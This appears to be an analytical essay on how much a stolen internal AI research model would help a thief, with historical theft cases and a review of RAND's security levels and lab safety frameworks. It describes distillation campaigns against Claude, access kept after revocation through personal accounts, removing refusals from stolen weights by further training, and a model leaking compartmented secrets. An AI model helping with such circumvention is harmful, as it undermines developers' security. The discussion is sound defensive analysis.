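DeepSeek had a strong team but fewer chips than its American rivals. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model. That figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending well above $500 million and its server spending at around $1.6 billion. These totals aren't directly comparable with the cost of one run, because a company uses its servers for years and for many models. But someone who stole the recipe for V3 and had $5.6 million could pay for only one run, and would have no money left to investigate if it failed.

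Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind the first proprietary model to reach the same score. A good team with a modest cluster can evidently follow the leaders quite closely. It's less clear how much DeepSeek owed to its own know-how, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to algorithmic innovations, including its use of outputs from reasoning models. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that he hadn't seen conclusive evidence that R1 learned from OpenAI's o1. He also thought that American companies were further ahead of DeepSeek than some people realised, largely because of compute.

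xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had chips in abundance. It began in 2023, and two years later it had one of the ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' comparison. A very large cluster seems to have helped it catch up quickly, but its founders also included researchers from other leading labs, so the chips weren't its only advantage.

By February 2026 xAI had lost half its founders, and former employees complained that it was "stuck in the catch-up phase", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. A later Decoder article, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, relayed a report by The Information that the pre-training team had shrunk to fewer than five people. Four leaders of xAI's coding work had left within months, and one employee had accidentally deleted critical training data, which set work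 back by two to three weeks.

The deletion is a small natural test of what a model can replace. xAI still had its trained models, but it lost weeks anyway. It didn't lose years, though, so this particular data can't have been very hard to replace. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has also discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train xAI's Grok models, so even a company with a huge cluster was apparently looking hard for data.

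Musk was meanwhile renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. That fits the idea that xAI lacked people more than chips, but he may have rented it out because it paid well. The reports also rely on unnamed sources and unhappy former employees. xAI has continued to release new versions of Grok.

Meta had chips, data and some of the most advanced training software in the industry, yet Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. The company hired a new team under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Axios described as Meta's first AI model under Wang. Much of the rest of the company had stayed the same, so the new people probably made a difference.

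The newcomers may have helped in two ways. They might have organised the work better and chosen better experiments, which would support the view that the assets surrounding a model matter. They might also have brought knowledge of other labs' recipes, in which case a stolen model containing those recipes could have provided some of the same benefit. Meta's leaders also gave the project more money and attention, and the team had another year of public research to draw on.

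The Meta case suggests that a stolen research model would most benefit a company that has everything except good recent models, because it could use the file straight away. Meta took about ten months from hiring Wang to releasing Muse Spark. A company in its position that stole a model could have skipped that wait, but only for that one model.

### What leaves with the staff

Researchers who change jobs take some of a lab's know-how with them. Toner told the Senate committee that an algorithmic secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets from one company to another. The Meta paper on training with 100,000 chips lists one author at Thinking Machines and another, Sergey Edunov, at Genesis Molecular AI. Edunov was a core contributor to Llama 3.

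A researcher who changes jobs is roughly comparable to a stolen research model. She remembers which methods worked and has judgement that nobody wrote down, but she takes no chips or datasets and can do only one person's work. The model may retain far more detail and can run as thousands of copies, but it has learned only from what the lab recorded. If researchers who change jobs do well at their new companies, their know-how doesn't depend much on the organisation they left.

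Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. Staff moves could explain this, but so could companies reading the same papers and buying similar chips. Teams also tend to move together, as Meta's recruits partly did, and people who already work well together bring some of their old organisation with them. Successful moves are also easier to notice, because a researcher who finds that her methods don't work on another company's systems is unlikely to publish a paper about it.

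xAI presumably kept its code, documents and experiment records when its founders left. If those records had contained most of the know-how, the founders' successors should have been able to continue without much trouble, but former employees' accounts suggest that they struggled. This is some evidence that a model trained on the same records would also lack much of the know-how, but it is weak, because departures also damage morale and leave fewer people to do the work.

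### Distillation, the cheaper way to copy

A competitor can learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It judged these exchanges to be distillation attempts that breached its terms.

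This is cheap by the standards of AI development. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000. Brundage mentions a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. Stealing a weight file could cost far less, especially with help from an employee, but the attempt carries risks that opening an account does not.

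Toner stressed that distillation can't steal a whole model. It mostly supplies training data, so the copier still needs a base model, chips and a way to train. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind American ones, and said Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". She thought theft and other causes, including legitimate ones, were at least as important. She didn't estimate in her testimony how much each contributes, and said public information doesn't show how much distillation helps.

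xAI is a useful comparison because it had both the chips and the outputs. It reportedly trained its coding model on Claude's answers for months. When Anthropic revoked its access in January, engineers carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary. By its former employees' account, none of this got xAI out of the catch-up phase. Copying answers may help a company approach another lab's model without helping it find what comes next.

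MiniMax, which Anthropic named, also spent the largest share of its research compute on final training runs of any company in Denain and Wu's comparison. If it was already using other models' outputs in 2025, it might have needed fewer experiments and less data work. That would be another reason not to treat its spending as a measure of what recipes alone are worth.

Outsiders can't distil an internal research model, meaning train their own model on its outputs, because they can't send it prompts. They would have to steal it or wait for a public model with the same abilities. Thieves who had the weights could prompt the model without usage limits or monitoring. They would also see the probability it assigned to every possible next token, which is more useful for training another model than the chosen token alone. The stolen model would therefore save them part of the lab's data work, even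 if they never used it to do research.

### How long a lead lasts

The value of a stolen model depends on how soon the thief could have obtained something equally good without stealing it. Open-weight models provide a rough measure, since anyone can download them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's earlier averages were three months and 7 points.

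The lag of open-weight models differs on other measures. Mozilla compared models by the length of task they can complete, using METR's data. For each open-weight release, Raschka looked up how much earlier a proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute found a longer lag in cybersecurity, in tests covered by The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a similar gap on Epoch's own cyber index.

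| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China's best) | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo (America's best) | 175 days at release |
| AI Security Institute, separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AI Security Institute, simulated network attacks | About 7 months |
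| Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The lags are longer on tasks closer to what a research agent does, such as working through a simulated attack with 32 steps. The institute puts less weight on that result because it comes from few scenarios. Open-weight models may also do better on public tests than in practice. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from companies hosting open models badly.

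The measures also disagree about the trend. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap should soon close. Epoch's average gap, however, has grown from three months to four. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, so its more optimistic figure warrants some caution.

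All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, but a thief could take the model earlier. Labs have kept some models in-house for six weeks to six months before release, which would turn a four-month public lag into a head start of roughly 5.5 to 10 months. If the public lag is twice as long, as the private benchmarks suggest, the head start would be 9.5 to 14 months.

Not every thief would get that head start, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, takes up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla says most people who have Kimi K3 can't run it, and the same would be true of a stolen model of that size. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the best one overall.

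The head start could grow if labs stop releasing their best research models, as Delaney and colleagues expect. When leaders put a new kind of model on sale, followers can see that it works, measure how well it does and train on its answers. Anthropic has accused companies including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of this last practice, known as distillation. Followers would learn much less from a research model that never left the lab, so today's four-month lag may be a poor guide to how long its advantage would last.

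Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a technique loses its value when something better replaces it or another developer discovers it independently. They write that some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. A thief can't easily tell which kind it has, whereas a lab with active researchers finds out sooner because it is running the experiments that would replace the old technique.

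A model file falls behind the frontier more predictably. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the proprietary frontier by Raschka's measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, with its weights and score unchanged. A stolen model would also fall one day further behind each day until its holder built a better one.

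## What did earlier thieves and copiers of advanced technology gain?

People have stolen or copied advanced technology many times, sometimes with complete plans and sometimes with a working machine. Most eventually succeeded, but often only after years of rebuilding things that the plans left out because the original developers already had them.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge. The sociologist Collins (2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't or haven't set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. A careful manual could include what scientists haven't yet recorded, but it would still omit whatever they can't set out in these forms.

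What a copier gains also depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company's absorptive capacity depends on the research it has already done itself. A chemist, for example, can follow a rival's laboratory notes and tell which lines matter because she has run similar reactions.

### Lasers built from written instructions

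In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that it had first run in 1968 and kept secret. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build it. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. Four of the twelve main transfers of knowledge involved a person moving for a long period. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had.

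Some of the gaps in the written sources were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it. A thief with internal records could fill those gaps, but the records wouldn't contain what the inventors didn't know themselves. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. A British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. In another case, success depended on a transformer's inductance, which people had thought unimportant.

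Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them couldn't do it. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. An AI training recipe could mislead a thief in the same way, since a list of settings doesn't show which ones matter and which were picked by accident.

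Collins studied a few laboratories soon after the device's invention, and the need for tacit knowledge often shrinks as a technology matures. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that people could learn to use with ordinary training.

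### The first atomic bombs

Recruits who arrived at Los Alamos in April 1943 heard lectures that already contained the basic idea of an atomic bomb and much of the physics. The project's leaders badly underestimated the remaining work, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. An early plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

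The physicists had expected to get a gun from the military that would fire one piece of uranium into another. No suitable gun existed, so they had to design one. They did not discover until 1944, when they measured plutonium from the new reactors, that it gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples they had studied before. A plutonium gun would probably have fizzled, so they switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

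Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed documents about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists therefore knew that a bomb was possible and which design had worked. As Dennis points out, they still had to create an entire nuclear industry and reinvent many of the practices that the Americans developed. This took four years, slightly longer than the American project.

The spying may still have saved the Soviet Union time, because a country recovering from the war might have taken much longer without it. Historians mostly estimate that it saved one to three years, but nobody can check these estimates. Fuchs's documents could help the Soviet programme avoid some mistakes, but the programme still had to produce its own plutonium.

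Britain had scientists at Los Alamos and later had access to Fuchs in person. It still had trouble copying the plutonium bomb and ended up with a slightly different design, partly because its engineers feared the American version might arm itself in flight.

In 1952 the American government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. In one, the explosion didn't bring down the tower that held the bomb. This is evidence about research capacity, since a capable team with all of another laboratory's explicit knowledge still couldn't design a different weapon at the first attempt. It is weaker evidence about copying an existing weapon, because the designers were trying new materials and methods.

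According to news reports that Dennis treats with caution, in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this had little effect on how fast Pakistan developed a bomb. If the reports are right, a shortage of uranium can't fully explain why the blueprints helped so little, and a lack of tacit knowledge becomes a more likely explanation.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if one generation of designers stopped work without training the next, later designers would have to partly reinvent the bomb. The designers they interviewed used simulation programs with 100,000 to a million lines of code. The designers said these programs explained at most 95% of what happened in an explosion, and sometimes only half. A prediction within 25% of the measured yield counted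 as pretty good.

Designers had to keep correcting the programs against real explosions. Dennis reports that between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests checked the programs rather than a particular weapon. He also reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer who could judge the effect of a small change. By his account, the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. Weapons designers had some reason to stress the need for tests and experienced staff, since their laboratories depended on both.

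Dennis concludes that a country without the tacit knowledge can probably still build a bomb, but it will have more early failures, spend more and take longer.

### A bomber copied piece by piece

The Soviet Union had actual aircraft to work from, not just documents, when it copied the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan, and the Soviet government kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the plane. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, nearly five years after the original.

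With a complete aircraft, the engineers could examine any part, but they couldn't tell from measurements how the Americans had made it. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so the engineers had to recalculate thicknesses throughout the plane to keep it from becoming too heavy or too weak. Soviet factories also had to learn to produce unfamiliar materials and instruments, and the copy used Soviet engines.

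Copying probably saved several years compared with developing a similar bomber from scratch, though the exact number is unknown. The skills that the factories gained also helped with later Soviet aircraft. But American designers were already replacing the bomber that the Soviets had copied. The prototype of the B-47, a jet bomber, flew seven months after the Tu-4's first flight.

### What espionage was worth to East Germany

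Single cases can't show how much stolen knowledge is worth on average. East Germany provides better evidence because its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home, and most of it survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the database to estimate how this espionage affected East German industry. A working paper of the same name (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes 189,725 pieces of information that the Stasi received from nearly 3,000 informants between 1968 and 1989.

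Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, which let the economists match most items to 16 industries. For each industry, they compared the flow of information with later changes in total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital that went into it. In simplified form, they estimated

change in ln(West German TFP ÷ East German TFP) = β × (items received ÷ East German output) + other factors

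Both the change and the flow of items covered three-year periods. The other factors included patenting, the existing productivity gap, and lasting differences between industries. In the working paper, β was −0.049, so industries that received more information caught up faster. An increase of one standard deviation in information received, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 7% over three years (0.049 × 1.4 ≈ 0.07).

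The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were going to catch up anyway. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only informants already active in 1970, and another using the loss of information when informants dropped out. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also found no clear relationship between the Stasi's information and productivity in 18 other countries, which hadn't received it.

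Twenty years of spying closed only a small part of the productivity gap between East and West Germany. The 2020 paper estimates that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version put the reduction at only about 6%. That version also put East German productivity at about 35% of the West German level in 1989. Even with the larger estimate, it would have been about 30% without espionage.

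Espionage was nevertheless very cheap. The working paper values the benefit at roughly 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. A former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget at 13.5 million West German marks plus 17.5 million East German ones. These figures are rough, and the budget probably leaves out some costs, but even if the true cost was ten times higher, the benefit would still have exceeded it.

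East Germany's electronics and computing sector received by far the most stolen information, more than 100,000 items, but still fell further behind West Germany's. West German productivity in this sector was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without espionage, it would have been 6.6 times the East German level, according to Glitz and Meyersson's simulation. A steady supply of secrets slowed the decline but didn't reverse it, which is probably the study's most relevant result for a thief in a fast-moving field like AI.

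The stolen information also helped strong industries much more than weak ones:

| East German industries, by how far they trailed West Germany | Estimated effect of espionage on the gap (β) |
|---|---|
| Closest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Furthest quarter | −0.032 (not statistically different from zero) |

The same amount of information helped the quarter of industries closest to West Germany's technological level about six times as much as it helped the third quarter. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the stronger industries were better able to use what they received, an ability called absorptive capacity, although they didn't measure it directly.

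Most of the benefit seems to have come from very few items. The Stasi gave its top rating to only 2.8% of the items it graded, and those had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items rated average or valuable, which made up most of the collection, had no detectable effect. The lowest-rated items also seemed to help a little, so the Stasi may not always have known what was useful.

Espionage partly replaced East Germany's own research, which Glitz and Meyersson measured by patent applications. One standard deviation more stolen information was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, where the average was 0.31. When Germany reunified in 1990, East German companies lost their informants and had to compete with Western companies that had decades of experience doing their own research. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether dependence on espionage contributed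 to the East German companies' poor performance afterwards.

East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, so it had fewer legal ways to obtain technology than an AI developer has today. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025), a more recent study, covers companies in open markets. It compiles 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies, 80% of which benefited China. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. There was no such fall at companies where the theft failed.

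The thieves gained little. American exports in the affected industries dropped by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports fell at first and then only recovered. Kao and Tadepalli take this to mean that Chinese companies couldn't fully use what they had obtained. But exports don't capture the value of stolen technology that a country uses at home or in its armed forces. The victims' losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an established technology can stay valuable for a long time. AI companies spend heavily on research and replace their technology quickly, so they might lose less.

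### Skill that travels as a file

A research agent differs from everything these thieves obtained because it can act on what it has learned, so it doesn't fit the usual distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of the two. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and so copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge hasn't been put into words, so it can't be passed on by such impersonal means alone.

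That second "therefore" doesn't hold for a trained agent. An agent may have become good at finding faults through practice, without anyone describing how it does so. Its skill is tacit by the first half of the definition, but anyone with the weights can copy it exactly. In this respect, a stolen agent is more like a PCR machine than a paper about lasers, since it packages an ability that used to depend on unusually skilled people.

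An agent could also replace some of the visits and telephone calls that the British laser builders needed. Some of the scientists Collins interviewed answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask. A thief could tell an agent to inspect the whole set-up and list everything that looks wrong. The agent could then run the code, read any errors, make a change and try again.

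Two lasers built from the same drawing may differ in ways nobody thought to check, but an exact copy of a program will usually behave the same way on the same hardware. The laser study therefore probably overstates how much trouble a thief would have with stolen code.

If nobody in the lab found out why a training method works, an agent trained on the lab's records would still have no explanation to repeat. It might make up a convincing one, which could waste more of the thief's time than a manual that left the explanation out.

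A model can also remember a method without being able to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra had this trouble in Epoch AI's test, much like someone trying to build a laser from the article alone. An agent that had practised a technique inside the lab would have experience closer to that of a scientist who had already built a laser and could make another in days.

### Tools, materials and new results

That experience would come from one lab's tools and hardware. AI companies tune much of their code to particular chips, so a thief with another manufacturer's chips would face a problem like the one Soviet engineers had when they copied the B-29 using metric sheet metal. A good coding agent could rewrite much of the code and test each new version automatically, so the conversion should take far less time than it took Tupolev's engineers and factories.

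The agent's habits might also need to change. If it has learned that a certain warning usually means a bad network cable in the lab's cluster, it may look for a bad cable in another cluster where the warning means something else. Human engineers who change jobs have the same problem and usually adapt.

The lesson about materials applies almost unchanged to a stolen model, because the file doesn't come with chips, just as Fuchs's documents didn't come with plutonium. But a thief can buy or rent chips, while nobody was selling plutonium in 1945. A rich company might get enough chips within months. A country that couldn't buy enough advanced chips might have to build factories to make them first, which would put it in a position much more like the Soviet Union's.

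The need for new experimental results is harder to avoid. The Los Alamos physicists had excellent theories but still had to measure reactor plutonium, and later designers needed test explosions to correct their computer programs. A stolen agent could propose an experiment and predict the outcome, but the thief would have to run the experiment to find out whether the prediction was right. This applies to everything the lab hadn't tested when it trained the agent, including most of what the thief would need to know to build a better model.

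A stolen research agent would become outdated, as the Tu-4 did, but it could start work on the next model straight away. Soviet engineers had to apply what they had learned from copying the bomber to later aircraft themselves. How far the agent got would depend on the experiments the thief could afford.

### Whether an agent can make up for a weak thief

Stolen blueprints should help strong industries most, because someone has to understand them. A research agent supplies some of that understanding. It could read a stolen repository, explain the code to newcomers and get it running. A thief far behind the frontier might therefore gain more from a stolen agent than the weakest East German industries gained from stolen documents.

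The agent couldn't yet replace a good research staff, though. The Stasi's best items were a tiny fraction of what it collected, and much of the skill in using stolen knowledge is recognising which parts matter. Agents did poorly at this kind of judgement in the independent tests.

Stolen information seems to have weakened East Germany's own research, but it is less clear whether a stolen agent would have the same effect on the thief's research. A stolen design replaces work the thief's engineers would otherwise have done, whereas an agent adds labour they can direct. A company could use the agent to try ideas its staff never had time for.

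A thief with lasting access to the lab's network might be tempted to wait and steal the next model rather than train researchers and run experiments, because stealing would cost less. If the lab then found the intruder and cut off access, the thief would have an ageing model and too few experienced people to build its successor.

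## Which view should set how strongly internal models are protected?

Keeping spies out would also slow the lab's own research, because many security measures hinder staff too. A lab that believes the portable-copy view should accept a good deal of delay to protect its research model, while one that believes the surrounding-assets view could treat the model like any other valuable file and worry more about its chips and people. Neither lab can wait for proof of which view is right, since secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to set up.

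### RAND's levels and what they cost

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND published a five-level scale for protecting model weights after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching scale for algorithmic insights. A weight security level (WSL) and an insight security level (ISL) with the same number are meant to stop the same attackers. The insight levels build on the weight levels, so a lab first secures its models and then adds measures for its code, documents and conversations.

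| Level | Attackers it aims to stop | Approximate limit of their resources | Examples of measures for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Keep internal test models off the public internet |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of unusual staff behaviour |
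| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work, government-style clearance, living quarters on site |

A compartment is a body of information that only a named group of people may see. At level 5, nobody may have access to more than one of the top compartments. This is awkward for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

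No level guarantees complete protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 to 4 as likely to stop most or all of the relevant attacks, but say only that level 5 "could plausibly" stop most of them. They also estimate that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level-4 operations a year. At $10 million each, these operations cost far less than training a leading model.

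Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good security practice and add little burden. At level 3 staff begin to notice the restrictions, and levels 4 and 5 change how the whole organisation works. Protecting insights is more disruptive than protecting weights because researchers need to read code and talk to each other. Under WSL2, a lab keeps weights only on servers, and most staff can still use the model because they don't need to read the file.

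Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not quantify the lost research time. Most of the twenty experts in their study were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense. The RAND framework leaves that decision to each organisation by design.

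### How training gathers scattered secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect even labs with fairly modest security (ISL2) to keep a model within the same security boundary as the insights it was trained on. Before training a model on sensitive design notes or evaluation data, a lab should explicitly review the risk. It should also limit the model so that its answers don't meaningfully increase the chance of a leak outside the boundary.

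A model can also leak information inside the boundary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant trained on a company's whole codebase, or able to search it, may suggest code from a repository that its user isn't allowed to open. This can happen by accident, or an intruder with an ordinary employee's login could ask for the code deliberately.

Suppose a lab divides its secrets among ten compartments and lets each researcher into one. A spy who recruits one researcher gets a tenth of the secrets. If the lab then trains one model on all ten compartments and lets everyone use it, the same researcher may learn some of the rest by asking the model. The lab could train the model to refuse such questions, but someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

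Several of RAND's higher-level measures conflict with training one model on everything. At ISL3, monitoring software raises an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one place, which is how a lab would assemble the training data for such a model. Systems at ISL3 also combine sensitive components only for as long as a particular job requires, then remove or restrict the combined copy, but a trained model is a combined copy that the lab keeps and uses every day.

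At ISL4, working copies of sensitive data expire automatically. A lab has no equally simple way to remove what a trained model learned from one document. ISL4 also includes canary traps, slightly altered versions of a recipe that help the lab trace a leak. A model trained on the altered versions might learn the wrong settings, which could mislead the lab's own agents as well as a thief.

Training therefore weakens compartments even if the model falls far short of the lab's research capacity. The surrounding-assets view is about how much a thief can do with the secrets, so someone who holds it can still agree that the lab has made them easier to steal together. The model needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive material it trained on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a lab might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. But it would make little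 sense to protect documents at ISL4 and a model trained on them at WSL2.

How much risk training an internal model adds depends on how well the lab had separated its secrets beforehand. Training adds less risk if most of the lab's code already sits in one repository that most engineers can read, as former and current staff have described at OpenAI. The model may also recall minor facts badly, as the experiments with invented biographies suggest.

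### What companies and governments require

Three leading developers have rules for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The discussion below uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, either of which may have been revised since.

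| Developer | What triggers stronger protection | Security at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress | Roughly RAND's level 4, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | The company's own "High" security controls |
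| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model can improve AI without human researchers, or produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards and security controls |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Roughly RAND's level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Roughly RAND's level 4 |

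Anthropic's second trigger refers to doubling the rate of progress, which it defines as making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double progress.

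Anthropic doesn't promise to reach level 4 by itself. It plans to do ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and to log every critical AI development activity so that AI systems can search the logs for threats. For the industry, it recommends controls that would work even against a company's chief executive. Under its recommendations, developers would need to defend only against attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies that all followed the rules wouldn't have to defend against each other.

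Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter on paper. The 2023 version relied on if-then commitments, which required tighter safeguards, such as those against weight theft, once a model became sufficiently capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't implement the next level's protections in time.

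The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections might set the pace of AI development. It still commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is under control. How strong that commitment is therefore depends on the size of Anthropic's lead.

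Protection against insiders is a particular gap. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it was then preparing for more dangerous models, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). But RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders. An employee who works on a research model every day is well placed to steal it or to question it about other people's work.

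Governments mostly let developers choose their own level of protection. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a signatory names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, including insiders, and chooses its defences accordingly. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. GovAI says company frameworks were a foundation for all three sets of rules.

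The companies' triggers measure how well a model does research inside the lab, with the lab's own chips and staff. They don't measure how well it would work for a thief, or take into account whether it was trained on confidential work. A model could contain most of a lab's recipes and still fall below every trigger because it wasn't very good at research. RAND's training-data rule would cover that model, so a lab needs both kinds of rule.

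Waiting for a trigger could also leave too little time, because level-5 facilities can take years to build. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that such a conclusion was becoming more subjective and harder to reach with confidence. Claude is still far from replacing every researcher at the company, but the share of research it leads has grown quickly since then.

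### Security for research at ten times the speed

Some people in AI safety argue that labs will need more than RAND's security level 4. They say that once AI makes AI research ten times faster, a lab needs state-proof security for its weights, and soon afterwards for its algorithmic secrets. They call security state-proof if a major power would probably fail to steal what it protects within two years, even if the theft were one of that power's few top cyber priorities. That is roughly the goal of RAND's level 5.

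The argument depends on how much a short lead would be worth. A lab that is three months ahead today would lose three months of progress to a thief. If research ran ten times faster, those three months would contain as much progress as 30 months do now. A state that doubted it could catch up any other way would have a strong reason to steal the model.

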